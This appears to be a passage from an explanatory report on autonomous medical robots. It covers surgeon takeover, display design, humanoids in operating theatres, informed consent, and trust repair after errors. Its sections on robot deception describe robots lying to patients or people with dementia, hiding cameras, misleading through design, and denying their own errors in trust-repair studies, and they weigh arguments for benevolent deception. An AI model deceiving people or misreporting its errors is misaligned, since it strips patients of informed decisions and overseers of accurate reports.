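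A surgeon can give corrections in the same everyday language, such as "move the left arm a bit to the left", without knowing any code or joint angles. In the eight tests, though, all the corrections came from the high-level network rather than a person. In one video, the tool for applying clips closes in on two tubes at once, and the network redirects it to one.

Spoken corrections make the robot easy to steer, but they explain very little. From "Move the left gripper closer to me", a surgeon can learn what will happen next, but not that the gripper missed, why it missed or how likely the next attempt is to work. None of the three outputs in step 1 is a reason or a measure of confidence. Because the instruction feeds into the network that moves the arms, it is more likely to be faithful than a sentence composed afterwards, but it explains only the robot's immediate aim, not the path it takes.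 If the high-level network mistook one tube for the other, it could still issue a clear and confident instruction to clip the wrong one.

The gallbladders were also on a bench, so they didn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing. The system still performed well when the Johns Hopkins team used red dye to imitate blood, but dye can't show how it would cope with tissue that moves or keeps bleeding. A surgeon therefore needs to know what kind of tissue a robot was trained and tested on, as well as how often it succeeded.

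### Operations on live animals in 2026

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, September 2026) reports that a robot with a learned controller removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits. The controller learned from 849 recordings of surgeons using ordinary hand-held instruments on other rabbits. It drove two robot arms, one to grasp and lift the appendix and the other to cut it with an electric current.

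The surgeon put the instruments in place, compared their positions with those in the recordings and handed control to the robot. The surgeon then pressed a key to indicate which of four phases the robot was in: approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut or cutting. The surgeon could take back control at any moment. The robot worked for 15 to 34 seconds in each successful operation, and all four rabbits survived the following week of observation.

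The keypress was necessary because the robot couldn't recognise the phase reliably. Yee and colleagues had trained software to do so from the camera images, but its output matched the surgeon's choice at only 24.6% of control steps, about the same as picking one of the four phases at random. In earlier tests on a rabbit cadaver, the software typically jumped to the final phase within about 10 seconds. In simulation, the controller completed its approach in 81% of runs when it received the correct phase, but only 25% when it relied on software trained on the surgeons' recordings.

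One of the most valuable things the robot could show its supervisor is the name of the phase it is acting on. A surgeon who saw "cutting" on the screen while the grasper was still searching for the appendix would know to stop the robot, even without an explanation of why the network chose that phase.

The fourth operation failed at the handover because one robot arm started with its joints in an awkward configuration, and an automatic safeguard stopped the arm before the controller could act. The surgeon finished by hand. Someone watching the instrument tips on the endoscope screen would probably have missed the problem with the joints outside the body, so a check before handover has to cover the robot as well as the patient.

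Yee and colleagues used other safeguards besides the surgeon's reactions. The robot could switch on the cutting current only if five conditions held, including that the cutting instrument's jaws were closed and that an operator had released a lock. The robot also had to abort if an instrument strayed more than 5 millimetres from its pivot at the opening in the abdomen. The largest error under the controller was 0.84 millimetres. Every reading above the limit that day came while a human was steering the robot, so handing control back to a person isn't automatically safer.

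A test on four rabbits in one day can't establish how safe the system is. With three successes in four, the true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The test also can't show how hours of watching would affect a surgeon's concentration, because nobody had to watch for more than about half a minute at a time.

No hospital lets a robot perform whole operations on its own. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes hospitals where surgeons remain in control while the robots gain better sensors and software. Robots may take on smaller tasks with patients first. A camera robot described in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* maintained the surgeon's view throughout complete operations on living subjects, and surgeons reported less workload than with a human assistant. Camera work is a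 good place to begin because the surgeon is already watching the image and will notice a mistake at once.

### Why it is hard to take over

When a robot performs most of an operation, the surgeon has to watch for rare failures and take over the difficult part when one occurs. People do both jobs badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, her 1983 essay on industrial control rooms. Automation takes away the routine practice that keeps people skilled, yet leaves them responsible for the cases it can't handle.

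There is now some evidence that doctors can lose skill when they work with automation, although it comes from software and not robots. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so differences between the patients could explain part of the fall. A surgeon who supervises a robot for a year might lose more skill than these doctors did, because she would give up practice with her hands as well as her eyes.

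Attention is the more immediate problem. In driving simulators, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found in 2017 that people under no pressure took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control of an automated car. A surgeon who is already watching the screen may react faster, but she still has to find the controls, see what both instruments are holding and decide what to do. The rabbit robot's instruments could move at up to 50 millimetres a second, so in two seconds they could travel 10 centimetres, far more than the distance between an appendix and something the surgeon must not cut.

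The surgeon can't guard against a robot's fast errors, so automatic limits have to stop those. Her job is to catch slower errors, such as a robot carefully dissecting in the wrong place. If an automatic stop leaves an artery half clipped, she needs to know that before she touches the controls, because releasing the instrument might cause bleeding.

Taking over can be awkward even when the surgeon is fully involved. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluated robots that learn to manage the thread while a surgeon stitches, and concluded that such help is feasible. But the surgeon usually has an instrument in each hand, so she might have to put one down to correct the robot. A voice command could let her keep hold of both, if the robot understood it in time.

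### Shared displays, force feedback and rehearsal

A shared display could help the surgeon follow what the robot is doing, so that she doesn't have to work out the situation from scratch when she takes over. Navab and Jiang (2026), in *Dyadic Partnership(DP)*, compare this with a self-parking car that shows the driver the obstacles it has detected and its planned path. They want surgical robots to show alternative plans, expected outcomes and uncertainty as well, so that surgeon and robot can settle on a plan together.

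This is a proposal, and they report no trial of it. They also cite a test in which AI video generators produced realistic pictures of surgery but often got the consequences of an action wrong. A display that used such a generator to preview the next cut might therefore be persuasive but mistaken. It would be safer to show measured information, such as the planned path over the live image and the areas the camera can't see.

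Force is harder to show on a screen. A surgeon operating by hand feels tissue tighten before it tears, but most robots have given her little sense of this. Nordqvist reports that in September 2026 the manufacturer Intuitive announced European clearance for force feedback on its da Vinci 5 surgical robot. A surgeon taking over from an autonomous robot would find this feedback useful just before the handover, when she needs to know how hard each arm is pulling.

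Robots can also give people information through sound. In *The Impact of Multisensory Feedback on Supporting Physicians in Robotic Ultrasound Interaction*, Song, Matinfar and colleagues (2026) had 30 people supervise a simulated ultrasound robot while analysing its images. They tracked how hard the probe was pressing on the patient using a visual signal, either alone or with one of two kinds of sound. With sound added, people reported less mental workload, found the system easier to use and could focus better on the images, but they monitored the force better with the visual signal alone.

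The most comfortable display made people worse at noticing what could hurt the patient, so a hospital team that chose displays by asking staff which they preferred would probably choose the wrong one for safety. The result may change with practice, since people already knew how to read a gauge but had to learn what the sounds meant. Only three participants were practising clinicians, and everyone analysed abstract shapes instead of real scans.

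Rehearsal could address both lost skill and slow reactions. Airlines make pilots practise rare failures in simulators, and surgical teams could do the same with a robot that stops without warning during a simulated operation. The hospital would time how long the surgeon took to regain safe control, rather than how long she took to press the button. It could also have surgeons perform some real operations without autonomy, so that their skills don't depend on the simulator alone. The assistants need practice too, because removing a stalled robot arm from a patient takes more than one person, and the surgeon may be at a console across the room.

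### Humanoids in the operating theatre

Human-shaped robots would bring these problems to the whole theatre team, because they walk among the staff. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes using a commercial humanoid, the Unitree G1, to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. A surgeon controlled the robot from a console throughout, so its autonomy was close to level 0.

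Both operations succeeded, apart from minor bleeding and a small bile leak in the second. From the first operation to the second, the surgeon's time at the controls fell from 56 minutes to 32, and the number of times the team had to set up or reposition the robot fell from eight to four. The American College of Surgeons notes that the procedures were slower than standard robotic surgery. In bench tests, the instrument tip followed a straight line to within about 1.3 millimetres but strayed by about 10 millimetres on a circle 8 centimetres wide, so a surgeon used to a da Vinci would need to know about the larger error before trying a curved cut.

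*Humanoid robots in the operating room* (Kernbach, Brat and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting much further from the patient. A humanoid would first have to pass laboratory tests and rehearsals in a mock theatre. It would then clean and prepare rooms between operations. It would have to meet safety targets in that work before fetching supplies or handing over instruments, as circulating and scrub nurses do now. The plan excludes high-risk surgical manoeuvres.

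The order makes sense, because a robot that drops a mop is unlikely to hurt anyone, and staff can learn its habits before it comes near a patient. But tasks described as "low risk" can still cause harm. A humanoid could brush against a sterile tray without reporting it and cause an infection days later, or fall over in a room full of cables. Kernbach and colleagues accept that wheeled robots may be the better choice at first. They also cite a robot whose success at placing objects rose from 32% to 71% with better training. That is a large improvement, but a 29% failure rate would be unacceptable for a scrub nurse placing instruments.

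A robot that cleans well may still be unable to hand over a scalpel. Experienced theatre teams work largely without speaking. A scrub nurse sees the surgeon's hand open and knows which instrument to put in it. The robot would need to read such cues and give equally clear ones, so that nurses could tell whether it has heard a request and whether it is about to let go.

Kernbach and colleagues suggest that experienced nurses could become "humanoid managers" who oversee robots in several theatres at once and take control remotely when necessary. This could relieve staff shortages, but it makes a quick takeover harder. If one nurse supervises four robots, and each independently needs her attention 10% of the time, at least two will need her at once about 5% of the time, or three minutes in every hour. That may be acceptable when the robots are mopping floors, but if one is holding an instrument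 over a patient, somebody in the room has to know how to make it let go.

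## May a robot soften or withhold the truth to avoid alarm?

A nurse who learns that a robot's grip is failing can take hold of the instrument. A patient lying under a probe can often do much less, and the news may frighten her. That gives hospitals a reason to have robots tell patients less than staff, or tell them more gently. But patients need the truth to decide whether to go ahead, and to protect themselves if something goes wrong.

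Hearing about a risk may not only frighten a patient but also lead her to refuse a scan she needs, or to expect pain and therefore feel more of it. In *Patient information leaflets*, a focus-group study of 35 patients from German family practices, long lists of side effects and drug interactions made people anxious and often led them to go back to their doctor for help.

### Consent and its exceptions

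Informed consent is permission from someone who understands what will happen, what harm it might do and what the alternatives are. The leading British case concerns Nadine Montgomery, a pregnant woman with diabetes. Her obstetrician didn't mention a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth, partly because she thought women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was left with severe disabilities.

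In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a doctor should have warned a patient about a risk. Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. The court added that a percentage alone cannot determine whether a risk is material. A small chance of bruising from a blood-drawing robot may matter little to most people but a lot to someone whose blood clots poorly.

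Doctors may withhold information under a narrow exception, often called therapeutic privilege. It covers disclosure that would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health", as quoted in UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* on the ruling. According to Carr (2023), in *The ‘therapeutic privilege exception’*, American courts first formulated the exception, and defendants rarely use it and even more rarely succeed. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, says in *Decision making and consent* that serious harm has to mean more than the patient becoming upset, refusing treatment or choosing something else.

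The American Medical Association went further and abandoned therapeutic privilege in June 2006 (O'Reilly, 2006, *AMA: Doctors must tell patients the whole story*). Its *Withholding information from patients* now treats withholding information without a patient's knowledge or consent as unethical, except in an emergency when the patient can't make an informed decision. Under its *Informed consent* (2024), doctors may begin emergency treatment before explaining it, but should explain it at the earliest opportunity. If a patient fainted, a needle robot could likewise withdraw at once and explain once she came round.

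American courts also don't treat a patient's likely refusal of treatment as a harm that justifies withholding information. LSU Law describes a doctor who hadn't told a psychiatric patient that antipsychotic drugs can cause tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. The doctor argued that the patient would otherwise have refused the drug. The court rejected this argument because the purpose of informed consent is to let people refuse. Hospitals that buy robots may be similarly tempted to leave out a robot's failure rate because patients who knew it might ask for a human. They would then be withholding the figure precisely because it matters to the patients' decision.

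Delay is easier to defend. The GMC allows a doctor to postpone sharing some information if she tells the patient there is more to discuss and records what she still has to say, why she is waiting and when she can say it. The AMA also asks for a definite plan, so that a delay doesn't become permanent.

All these duties fall on people. If a robot keeps quiet during a scan, that is the result of a decision somebody made when writing its software or choosing its settings, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision about consent. The clinicians responsible for the patient should therefore know what the robot will and won't tell her.

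### When a warning produces the symptom

The nocebo effect is a bad outcome caused by a patient's negative expectations rather than by the treatment. Luana Colloca's review, *The Nocebo Effect*, describes a trial of finasteride, a drug for an enlarged prostate. Of the men whose doctors warned them about sexual side effects, 43% reported them, compared with 15.3% of those who weren't warned. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* (Church, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for silodosin, another prostate drug. In a trial with 120 men, 43.3% of the informed group and 13.3% of the uninformed group reported reduced semen volume.

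The warnings probably caused fewer than two-thirds of these side effects, because some of the uninformed men probably had symptoms they didn't report. Both drugs can affect ejaculation, and a man who knows what to look for is more likely to notice a change and mention it.

Colloca also describes a study of lumbar puncture, in which a doctor inserts a needle into the lower back to collect fluid. Seven of the 15 patients who were told to expect a headache got one, and none of the 13 who weren't told did. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but a study of 28 people gives only a rough idea of its true size.

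For robots that touch people, the wording just before the contact may matter most. Before an anaesthetic injection, staff told some women in labour to expect "a big bee sting" and called it the worst part. They told others that the anaesthetic would numb the area and that they would be comfortable. The second group felt less pain, but the gentler wording left out the sting.

In another experiment, on patients recovering from surgery, a computer-controlled pump stopped giving them morphine or diazepam, a drug that reduces anxiety. Patients who knew it had stopped felt a sudden increase in pain or anxiety, while those who didn't know felt no change. Not telling patients spared them discomfort, but a patient who knew that the morphine had stopped could have asked for more.

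Warnings don't always have this effect. Church and colleagues describe a trial in which 152 people with back pain received acupuncture. Patients given more intense warnings about side effects reported 1.31 times as many, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 1.82, so the warnings may have had no effect. Among 116 psychiatric outpatients, those who received detailed information about side effects reported fewer of them and were less likely to stop their medication. That study wasn't randomised, so the groups may have differed from the start, but it is still a reason to doubt that saying less is always kinder. None of these studies involved a robot.

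### What gentler wording can do

A clinician can soften a warning without removing it by giving the chance that something won't happen instead of the chance that it will. Barnes, Faasse and colleagues (2019), in *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?*, found four studies that compared these two versions. In one, 292 patients with heart or lung disease were about to have a flu vaccination. Some heard that 40% of people get a sore arm and others that 60% don't. Those who heard the positive version reported fewer side effects and missed less work. Both groups in this study overestimated the risks, but the positive group's estimates were closer to the truth.

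Positive wording can also be inaccurate. In another study that Barnes and colleagues reviewed, people took a sham tablet after reading a leaflet about side effects. About 32% of those given the positive leaflet reported side effects, compared with 47% of those given the negative one. But the positive leaflet described headaches as "uncommon" while stating that 80% of people would not get them. A side effect that one person in five gets is not uncommon, and this misleading description may partly explain the difference in reported side effects.

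More recent results are less encouraging. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (Kube, Kelley and colleagues, 2026) found that negative wording made 244 people expect more side effects from most of the fictional drugs they read about. The researchers then applied an inactive cream to 179 people and told them it might cause itching. Only 11% reported an itch, and the wording made no significant difference. In a third experiment with 110 people, those who had heard about itching were no more likely to report it than those who hadn't. Because there was no nocebo effect to reduce, these experiments couldn't show whether framing would reduce one. But an older review, *Influencing Side-Effects to Medicinal Treatments*, found that playing down side effects helped in only one of five studies, the flu vaccine trial.

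A robot can avoid choosing between a positive and a negative frame by giving both the success rate and the failure rate. Before using the blood-drawing robot Aletta, for example, staff could say, "About 95 people in 100 need only one needle, and about 5 need another try." They could also name the benefit alongside the discomfort, as *Avoidance of nocebo effects by coincident naming of treatment benefits* proposes. An ultrasound robot might say that the probe will press firmly for ten seconds so the doctor gets a clear picture.

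Constant reassurance may backfire. *The "Are You OK?" Paradox* (O'Brien and Donnell, 2026), a review of 111 studies, suggests that repeatedly asking "are you OK?" can signal that something is wrong and draw attention to unpleasant sensations. The review mapped ideas in the research and didn't measure the size of this effect. A robot could easily ask too often, since one that asked every ten seconds would ask 30 times in a five-minute scan.

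Patients can also choose to hear less. Colloca and the bioethicist Franklin Miller call this authorised concealment. The clinician explains the nocebo effect and offers to leave out side effects that are mild and temporary, but always discloses serious or lasting ones. In *Informing About the Nocebo Effect Affects Patients’ Need for Information About Antidepressants*, 97 patients read a page about either the nocebo effect or the history of antidepressants, and those who read about the nocebo effect were less keen to receive full information about side effects. Critics object that leaving out anything is unethical, and pointless if patients can find it on the internet. The first objection is weaker when the patient chose this and can change her mind. A robot could offer a similar choice by asking, "Would you like me to tell you each time I press harder?"

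### When explanation calms people

Fuller information can reduce anxiety as well as cause it. The European Association of Urology's *VR could reduce anxiety for people undergoing medical procedures* (2026) reported on 150 patients in Southampton who were about to have lithotripsy, a treatment that breaks up kidney stones with sound waves. They watched a virtual-reality animation, set in an operating room, that showed how the waves would reach the stones and explained the main risks. Afterwards they reported understanding the procedure better and feeling less anxious, and the change was especially marked in patients aged 65 and over. HealthDay's *Patient satisfaction improved with virtual reality to explain shock wave lithotripsy* (2026) adds that the animation lasted three minutes and that 88% of patients strongly preferred to have VR included in future treatment.

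The researchers compared the same people before and after the animation, and neither report mentions a separate control group. Patients may have calmed down because they had been in the clinic for a while, because somebody was paying attention to them, or because the headset itself helped. *Virtual reality for pain management during extracorporeal lithotripsy* describes another team's pilot trial, which compared a 20-minute VR session, intended to ease pain and anxiety, with quiet rest. Showing the Southampton animation to half the patients on an ordinary screen would help to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the headset.

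Even so, 150 people heard about the risks of a procedure and on average felt calmer, so a hospital can't assume that frankness will frighten patients. Participants also saw the animation before the treatment, when they still had time to ask questions. A patient would have no time to ask them if a robot first mentioned a risk as its arm came down.

### Lying, omission, delay, gentle wording and misleading design

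People often use "withholding the truth" for several different things. Esposito, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboLeaks*, list three kinds of verbal deception from research on human communication: falsification, which is saying something false; concealment, which is leaving something out; and equivocation, which is being vague. Robots can also mislead through their design. Suppose an ultrasound arm has failed to get a clear picture of a patient's third knuckle:

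| What the robot does | Example | What the patient is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | "That picture is perfect." | A false belief, and no reason to ask |
| Omits | Moves to the next knuckle without comment | Probably the belief that all is well |
| Delays | "The nurse will talk to you about that picture when we finish." | The knowledge that there is more to hear |
| Words it gently | "That picture isn't clear enough yet, so I'd like to take another." | The truth |
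| Misleads by design | Shows a green tick after every knuckle, whatever the picture is like | A false belief, although no sentence was false |

Gentle wording becomes equivocation when the patient can no longer tell whether anything has gone wrong. "Just a short pause," for example, would be true whether the arm was refocusing or had broken down.

Esposito and colleagues suggest that a robot that deceives people for their own benefit could soften the deception with "leaks", small and apparently involuntary behaviours that hint that it isn't being truthful. They propose trying this in a low-risk puzzle game with students. Leaks would be a poor safeguard for patients, because a patient who missed the hint would be deceived, and Esposito and colleagues point out that research on human liars has found few dependable signs of lying.

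### Which deceptions do people accept?

In 2020, the philosopher John Danaher distinguished three kinds of robot deception. A robot can mislead people about the outside world, conceal an ability or internal state that it has, or suggest one that it lacks. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero et al., 2024) tested how people judge these kinds of deception. Each of 498 people recruited online read one of three stories, then rated how much they approved of the robot's behaviour, from −100 to 100, and how deceptive they found it, from 0 to 100.

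| Deception | Story | Approval | Deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the world | A care robot lies to Maria, an elderly woman, that her dead husband is still alive | +22.7 | 62.4 |
| Hidden ability | A housekeeping robot secretly records people in a rented home | −74.6 | 78.3 |
| Ability it lacks | A shop robot expresses pain while helping a colleague to move something heavy | −39.3 | 60.4 |

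People found the lie and the pretended pain about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the pretended pain. Their approval seems to have depended on the purpose of the deception. When asked to justify the lie, 58% said that it prevented harm or that it spared Maria's feelings. Only 10 people said that nothing could justify the lie, compared with 58 for the secret recording and 38 for the pretended pain.

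In the recording story, 111 people also accused the property's owner or manager of deception. A hospital that puts a robot with an undisclosed camera on a ward should therefore expect patients to blame the hospital as well as the robot.

Rosero and colleagues used only one story for each kind of deception, so their results can't separate the effect of the kind of deception from the effect of who benefited. The lie was meant to help Maria, while the recording served the property's owner. People might have been more forgiving of a robot that secretly watched for falls, and harsher about one that lied to a healthy patient to keep a clinic on schedule. Opinions about the lie also varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 59.4 points, so many people disapproved even though the average was positive. Everyone in the study judged the stories as an outsider rather than from Maria's position.

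The political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra has criticised Danaher's distinction between hidden and pretended abilities because people infer what is happening inside a robot from its surface. A ward robot with large painted eyes and a camera in its chest could mislead a patient in both ways at once. She might think it sees through the eyes and turn its head to the wall before undressing, unaware that the camera is still pointing at her.

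### The dispute over dementia care

People who care for someone with dementia regularly face the choice that Rosero and colleagues gave Maria's robot. They can correct a mistaken belief, go along with it or change the subject. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) discuss the debate over which to do in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, a review of 26 studies in which people with dementia met social robots.

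One argument for benevolent deception is that the truth does not help every listener. Most patients can use bad news to make a decision, or can grieve and gradually adjust. But if Maria forgets within an hour that her husband is dead, she may feel the pain of hearing it for the first time each time she is told, without being able to use the news or adjust to it. The review describes a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye. He began telling her that he was going shopping, which reassured her that he would soon be back. Other carers encourage someone to get dressed by saying that the family is on its way.

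Defenders can also point out that researchers have linked robots to less agitation, anxiety and depression in people with dementia. Wang, Perugia and colleagues acknowledge that some of these benefits may depend on people overestimating what the robot can do or feel. If so, a carer who corrected every false belief about the robot might also take away some of the comfort it provides.

Critics reply that a comforting falsehood still affects what someone does. A woman who expects her husband back from the shops may sit by the door for hours or go out to look for him. Dementia also fluctuates, so a person who can't take in the truth today may realise tomorrow that people have been lying to her. Carers may prefer the lie because it makes the evening easier, and they are usually the ones who judge whether it was kind. Wang, Perugia and colleagues found that assessments of when deception is acceptable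 mostly reflect the views of carers and researchers. The few studies that asked people with dementia relied mainly on what they thought afterwards.

Amanda and Noel Sharkey object to social robots in particular, arguing that giving a robot the appearance of a mind is itself deceptive because the robot has no thoughts or experiences. A more practical worry is that a robot might repeat the same line every evening long after anyone has checked whether it helps. The man who says he is going shopping can see his wife's face and change his story if it stops working.

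The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser ranks carers' options in a way that gives both sides some common ground. She says carers should first try distraction and redirection, which work within the person's view of events, and lie outright only to protect the person from physical or psychological harm. Maria's robot could ask how she and her husband met, without confirming that he is alive or telling her that he is dead. Rosero and colleagues didn't include this option, so people's approval of the lie doesn't show that they would prefer it to a change of subject. Families can also ask a person early in the illness what she would want later, much as the AMA advises doctors to ask patients, before any news arrives, how much they want to know.

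If nobody asked early enough, the disagreement comes down to whether deceiving someone wrongs her even if she never finds out and feels better for it. Experiments can't settle that, and they haven't settled the simpler question of when robots deceive people with dementia. Wang, Perugia and colleagues couldn't tell from the 26 studies which design features led to deception, partly because existing definitions of deception are hard to apply. Someone may stroke a robotic seal and talk to it while knowing that it is a machine. Wang and colleagues propose distinguishing such emotional engagement from a false belief, so that affection for a robot doesn't automatically count as evidence of deception.

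### Is the avatar with the probe a benevolent deception?

In the Munich experiment, a virtual doctor appeared to guide an ultrasound probe that a robot was actually moving. Her hand suggested an ability she lacked, and the versions that removed the robot from view also hid what was moving the probe. Sætra's criticism applies well here because a single animation encouraged both mistakes. The participants may not have been fooled, since each also had a scan from the robot alone, but a patient who only ever saw the avatar could be.

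The main defence of Maria's robot doesn't apply to most people having a scan, because they can understand and remember a sentence such as "The woman you'll see is an animation. A robot is holding the probe, and this button stops it." The fact that a robot is holding the probe is also plausibly material, since several participants wanted to watch the robot in case it malfunctioned. A patient who has been told this can still choose the headset if she would rather not see the arm, which would be a form of authorised concealment.

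The sentence might not spoil the effect, since films move people even though they know the actors are acting. Researchers could check by reading it to half of a new group before the scan. If that half showed less trust, some of the original trust had depended on a false belief, and the hospital would have no right to that part.

The defence is stronger for a patient with dementia, because she may forget the sentence before the probe reaches her arm. But she may also forget the stop button, and a convincing avatar would make it harder for her to notice a fault, so somebody would need to sit with her during the scan. That person could hold her other hand and talk to her, which might make the avatar unnecessary.

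### A true prognosis on a video screen

A doctor can tell a patient the truth and still tell it badly. In March 2019 Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old man with chronic lung disease, was in intensive care at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California. A wheeled robot with a screen came into his room, and a doctor told him over a video link that he was dying. Quintana had trouble hearing, so his granddaughter had to repeat some of what the doctor said. He died two days later.

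His family felt that the news should have come from a person in the room. Kaiser Permanente said it regretted falling short of the family's expectations, but that the call followed earlier visits by doctors and was not how he first learned of his diagnosis.

The problems were that Quintana couldn't hear properly, the doctor couldn't sit beside him, and a frightened relative had to relay the news. Nobody deceived him, and the robot made no decisions. The AMA asks doctors to communicate sensitively and to fit the amount and pace of information to what the patient can take in. Somebody could have asked Quintana earlier that day how he wanted to hear any news and who should be with him.

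Waiting for a doctor to come in person can also be unkind. A dying patient may lose hours he would have spent saying goodbye. At night, the only available specialist may be on a video call. A nurse at the bedside can then check that the patient has heard the doctor, and stay when the call ends.

A scanning robot has even less reason to break bad news, because it can't discuss treatment or answer the questions that would follow. If its software flags something worrying, it could say, "The doctor will go through the pictures with you at three o'clock." This delays the news only until a set time, provided someone has made the appointment. If the patient asks whether it has found anything, "no" would be a lie. The robot could truthfully say, "A doctor has to look at the pictures before anyone can tell you what they show," as long as a doctor reads every scan. It should give every patient the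 same answer, since people would soon learn what it meant if they heard it only when something was wrong.

### What should a robot say when it stops?

Suppose the ultrasound arm is scanning the woman with swollen knuckles when its confidence in the image falls below the limit. It lifts the probe and stops. The designers are considering whether it should then stay silent, give a raw error message such as "IMG CONF 0.41, MIN 0.60, HALT", or say "I have stopped. I am not sure of the image. A nurse is coming."

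Three questions can help decide whether the robot may hold something back from a patient. Could she decide differently if she knew it? Would telling her later repair any harm from the delay? Does a responsible person already know? Holding back is easiest to defend when she has nothing to decide, waiting does no harm, and someone is already dealing with the problem.

| Response | Could she decide differently if told more? | Is the delay reversible? | Does a responsible person know? |
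|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Yes. She could keep her hand still, ask for a person or end the scan | For a few seconds, but not if she goes home thinking the scan is complete | Only if the robot has separately alerted the nurse |
| Raw error message | Yes. She knows that something is wrong but not what to do | Yes, if someone explains it before she leaves | Only if the nurse sees it and understands it |
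| Plain statement | Probably not. She knows enough to wait, ask questions or leave | Yes. The nurse can fill in the details | Yes, if the last sentence is true |

The raw message is completely accurate, but the patient can't tell from it whether the problem is in the machine or her hand. The raw message belongs on the nurse's display and in the log, where an engineer can use it. The plain statement takes less than six seconds to say at a normal pace.

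Its order is roughly right too. *Designing Adaptive Explainable Interfaces for Agentic Health Assistants* (Kaars Sijpesteijn, 2026), a master's thesis, tested software health assistants on 11 people. Participants preferred to get the next step first, then a brief reason, with more detail if they asked for it. This is thin evidence, and the software couldn't physically touch anyone. A patient with a robot arm above her probably needs to know first that it has stopped.

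Until someone accepts the robot's alert, the robot should tell the patient "I have called a nurse." "A nurse is coming" would be more comforting, but it would present a guess as a fact. If nobody accepts the alert within, say, 30 seconds, the robot should alert someone else and tell the patient that it has done so.

"I am not sure of the image" could also alarm her if she takes it to mean that the image shows something sinister. "The picture isn't clear enough" is just as true and harder to misread. Adding "There's nothing wrong with your hand" would be wrong, because that hasn't been established. The GMC asks doctors to be clear about the limits of their knowledge, and a hospital should write its robots' messages to the same standard.

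Silence is acceptable for very brief stops. If the arm refocuses for two seconds three times on each of ten joints, announcing every stop with the full statement would add nearly three minutes of talking and might convince the patient that the scan was going badly. She has nothing to decide during those two seconds and loses nothing by hearing about them later. The robot could tell her at the start that it sometimes stops briefly to focus, then use only its light during each stop.

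Some patients may ask not to hear about blurred pictures at all. The robot can respect that while the scan continues. But if it never gets a usable picture of the third knuckle, somebody has to tell the patient before she leaves, because she may need to decide whether to come back.

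## What should happen after a robot makes a mistake?

If a robot takes a blurred image of a patient's knuckle, the patient needs another scan. If a ward robot drops a blood specimen, someone has to clean the floor and draw the patient's blood again, and the nurse has to decide whether to let the robot carry the next tube. Trust repair is whatever a robot or its operators say or do to restore trust after a failure. The right words may restore the nurse's trust without making the robot less likely to drop a tube, so the hospital also has to find out what went wrong, tell the people affected and keep records that an investigator can check.

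### How much trust does an error cost?

A single error can make most people stop following a robot. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016), a simulated robot guided people to a meeting room, either directly or on a detour around another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to leave the virtual building. Among those the robot had guided directly, 71% followed it again, compared with 24% of those it had taken on the detour. The effect of an error depends heavily on the setting, because when the same team ran an experiment with artificial smoke in a real building, everyone in the main test followed the robot, including those who had seen it get lost.

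People lose more trust in a robot after bigger errors, and they count some errors as big even when nothing breaks. In *The impact of peoples’ personal dispositions and personalities on their trust* (Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2018), people rated imagined mistakes by a home robot from 1 (small) to 7 (big). Putting a phone in the toaster to charge averaged 6.18, telling a visitor the owner's private information averaged 6.12, and leaving the pet hamster outside in very cold weather averaged 5.62. A hospital robot that reads out a diagnosis in a corridor might therefore lose as much trust as one that damages something.

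Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, studied repeated errors with a real robot. Each of 54 people took turns with a one-armed robot placing the pieces of six puzzles. In three of the puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding it. Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which had no errors, and 5.69 after the first error. Ratings after the second and third errors didn't differ significantly.

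Some people saw the same error three times and others saw three different ones. Variety made the robot seem less intelligent after the second error, perhaps because it suggested that several things were wrong, but it had no significant effect on trust. An error reduced trust more when it followed a mild one than when it followed a serious one, presumably because people who had seen a serious error already expected less. All the errors were harmless, and the researchers had warned participants to expect minor ones.

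Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite evidence that trust falls most sharply after the first failure, while Pagliarani and colleagues cite evidence that errors near the end of an interaction matter most. Both could be true for a nurse who works with a robot all week. But a patient may meet the robot only for a ten-minute scan, where one error could be both the first failure and close to the end of the interaction.

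### Apology, explanation, denial and promise

Most research on trust repair compares four responses. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof* gives the words that a virtual robot used with 164 people after loading the wrong box onto a conveyor belt:

| Response | What the robot said | How it might restore trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" | People forgive the robot |
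| Explanation | "I see that was the wrong serial number" | People understand the error |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong" | People blame something else |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" | People expect improvement |

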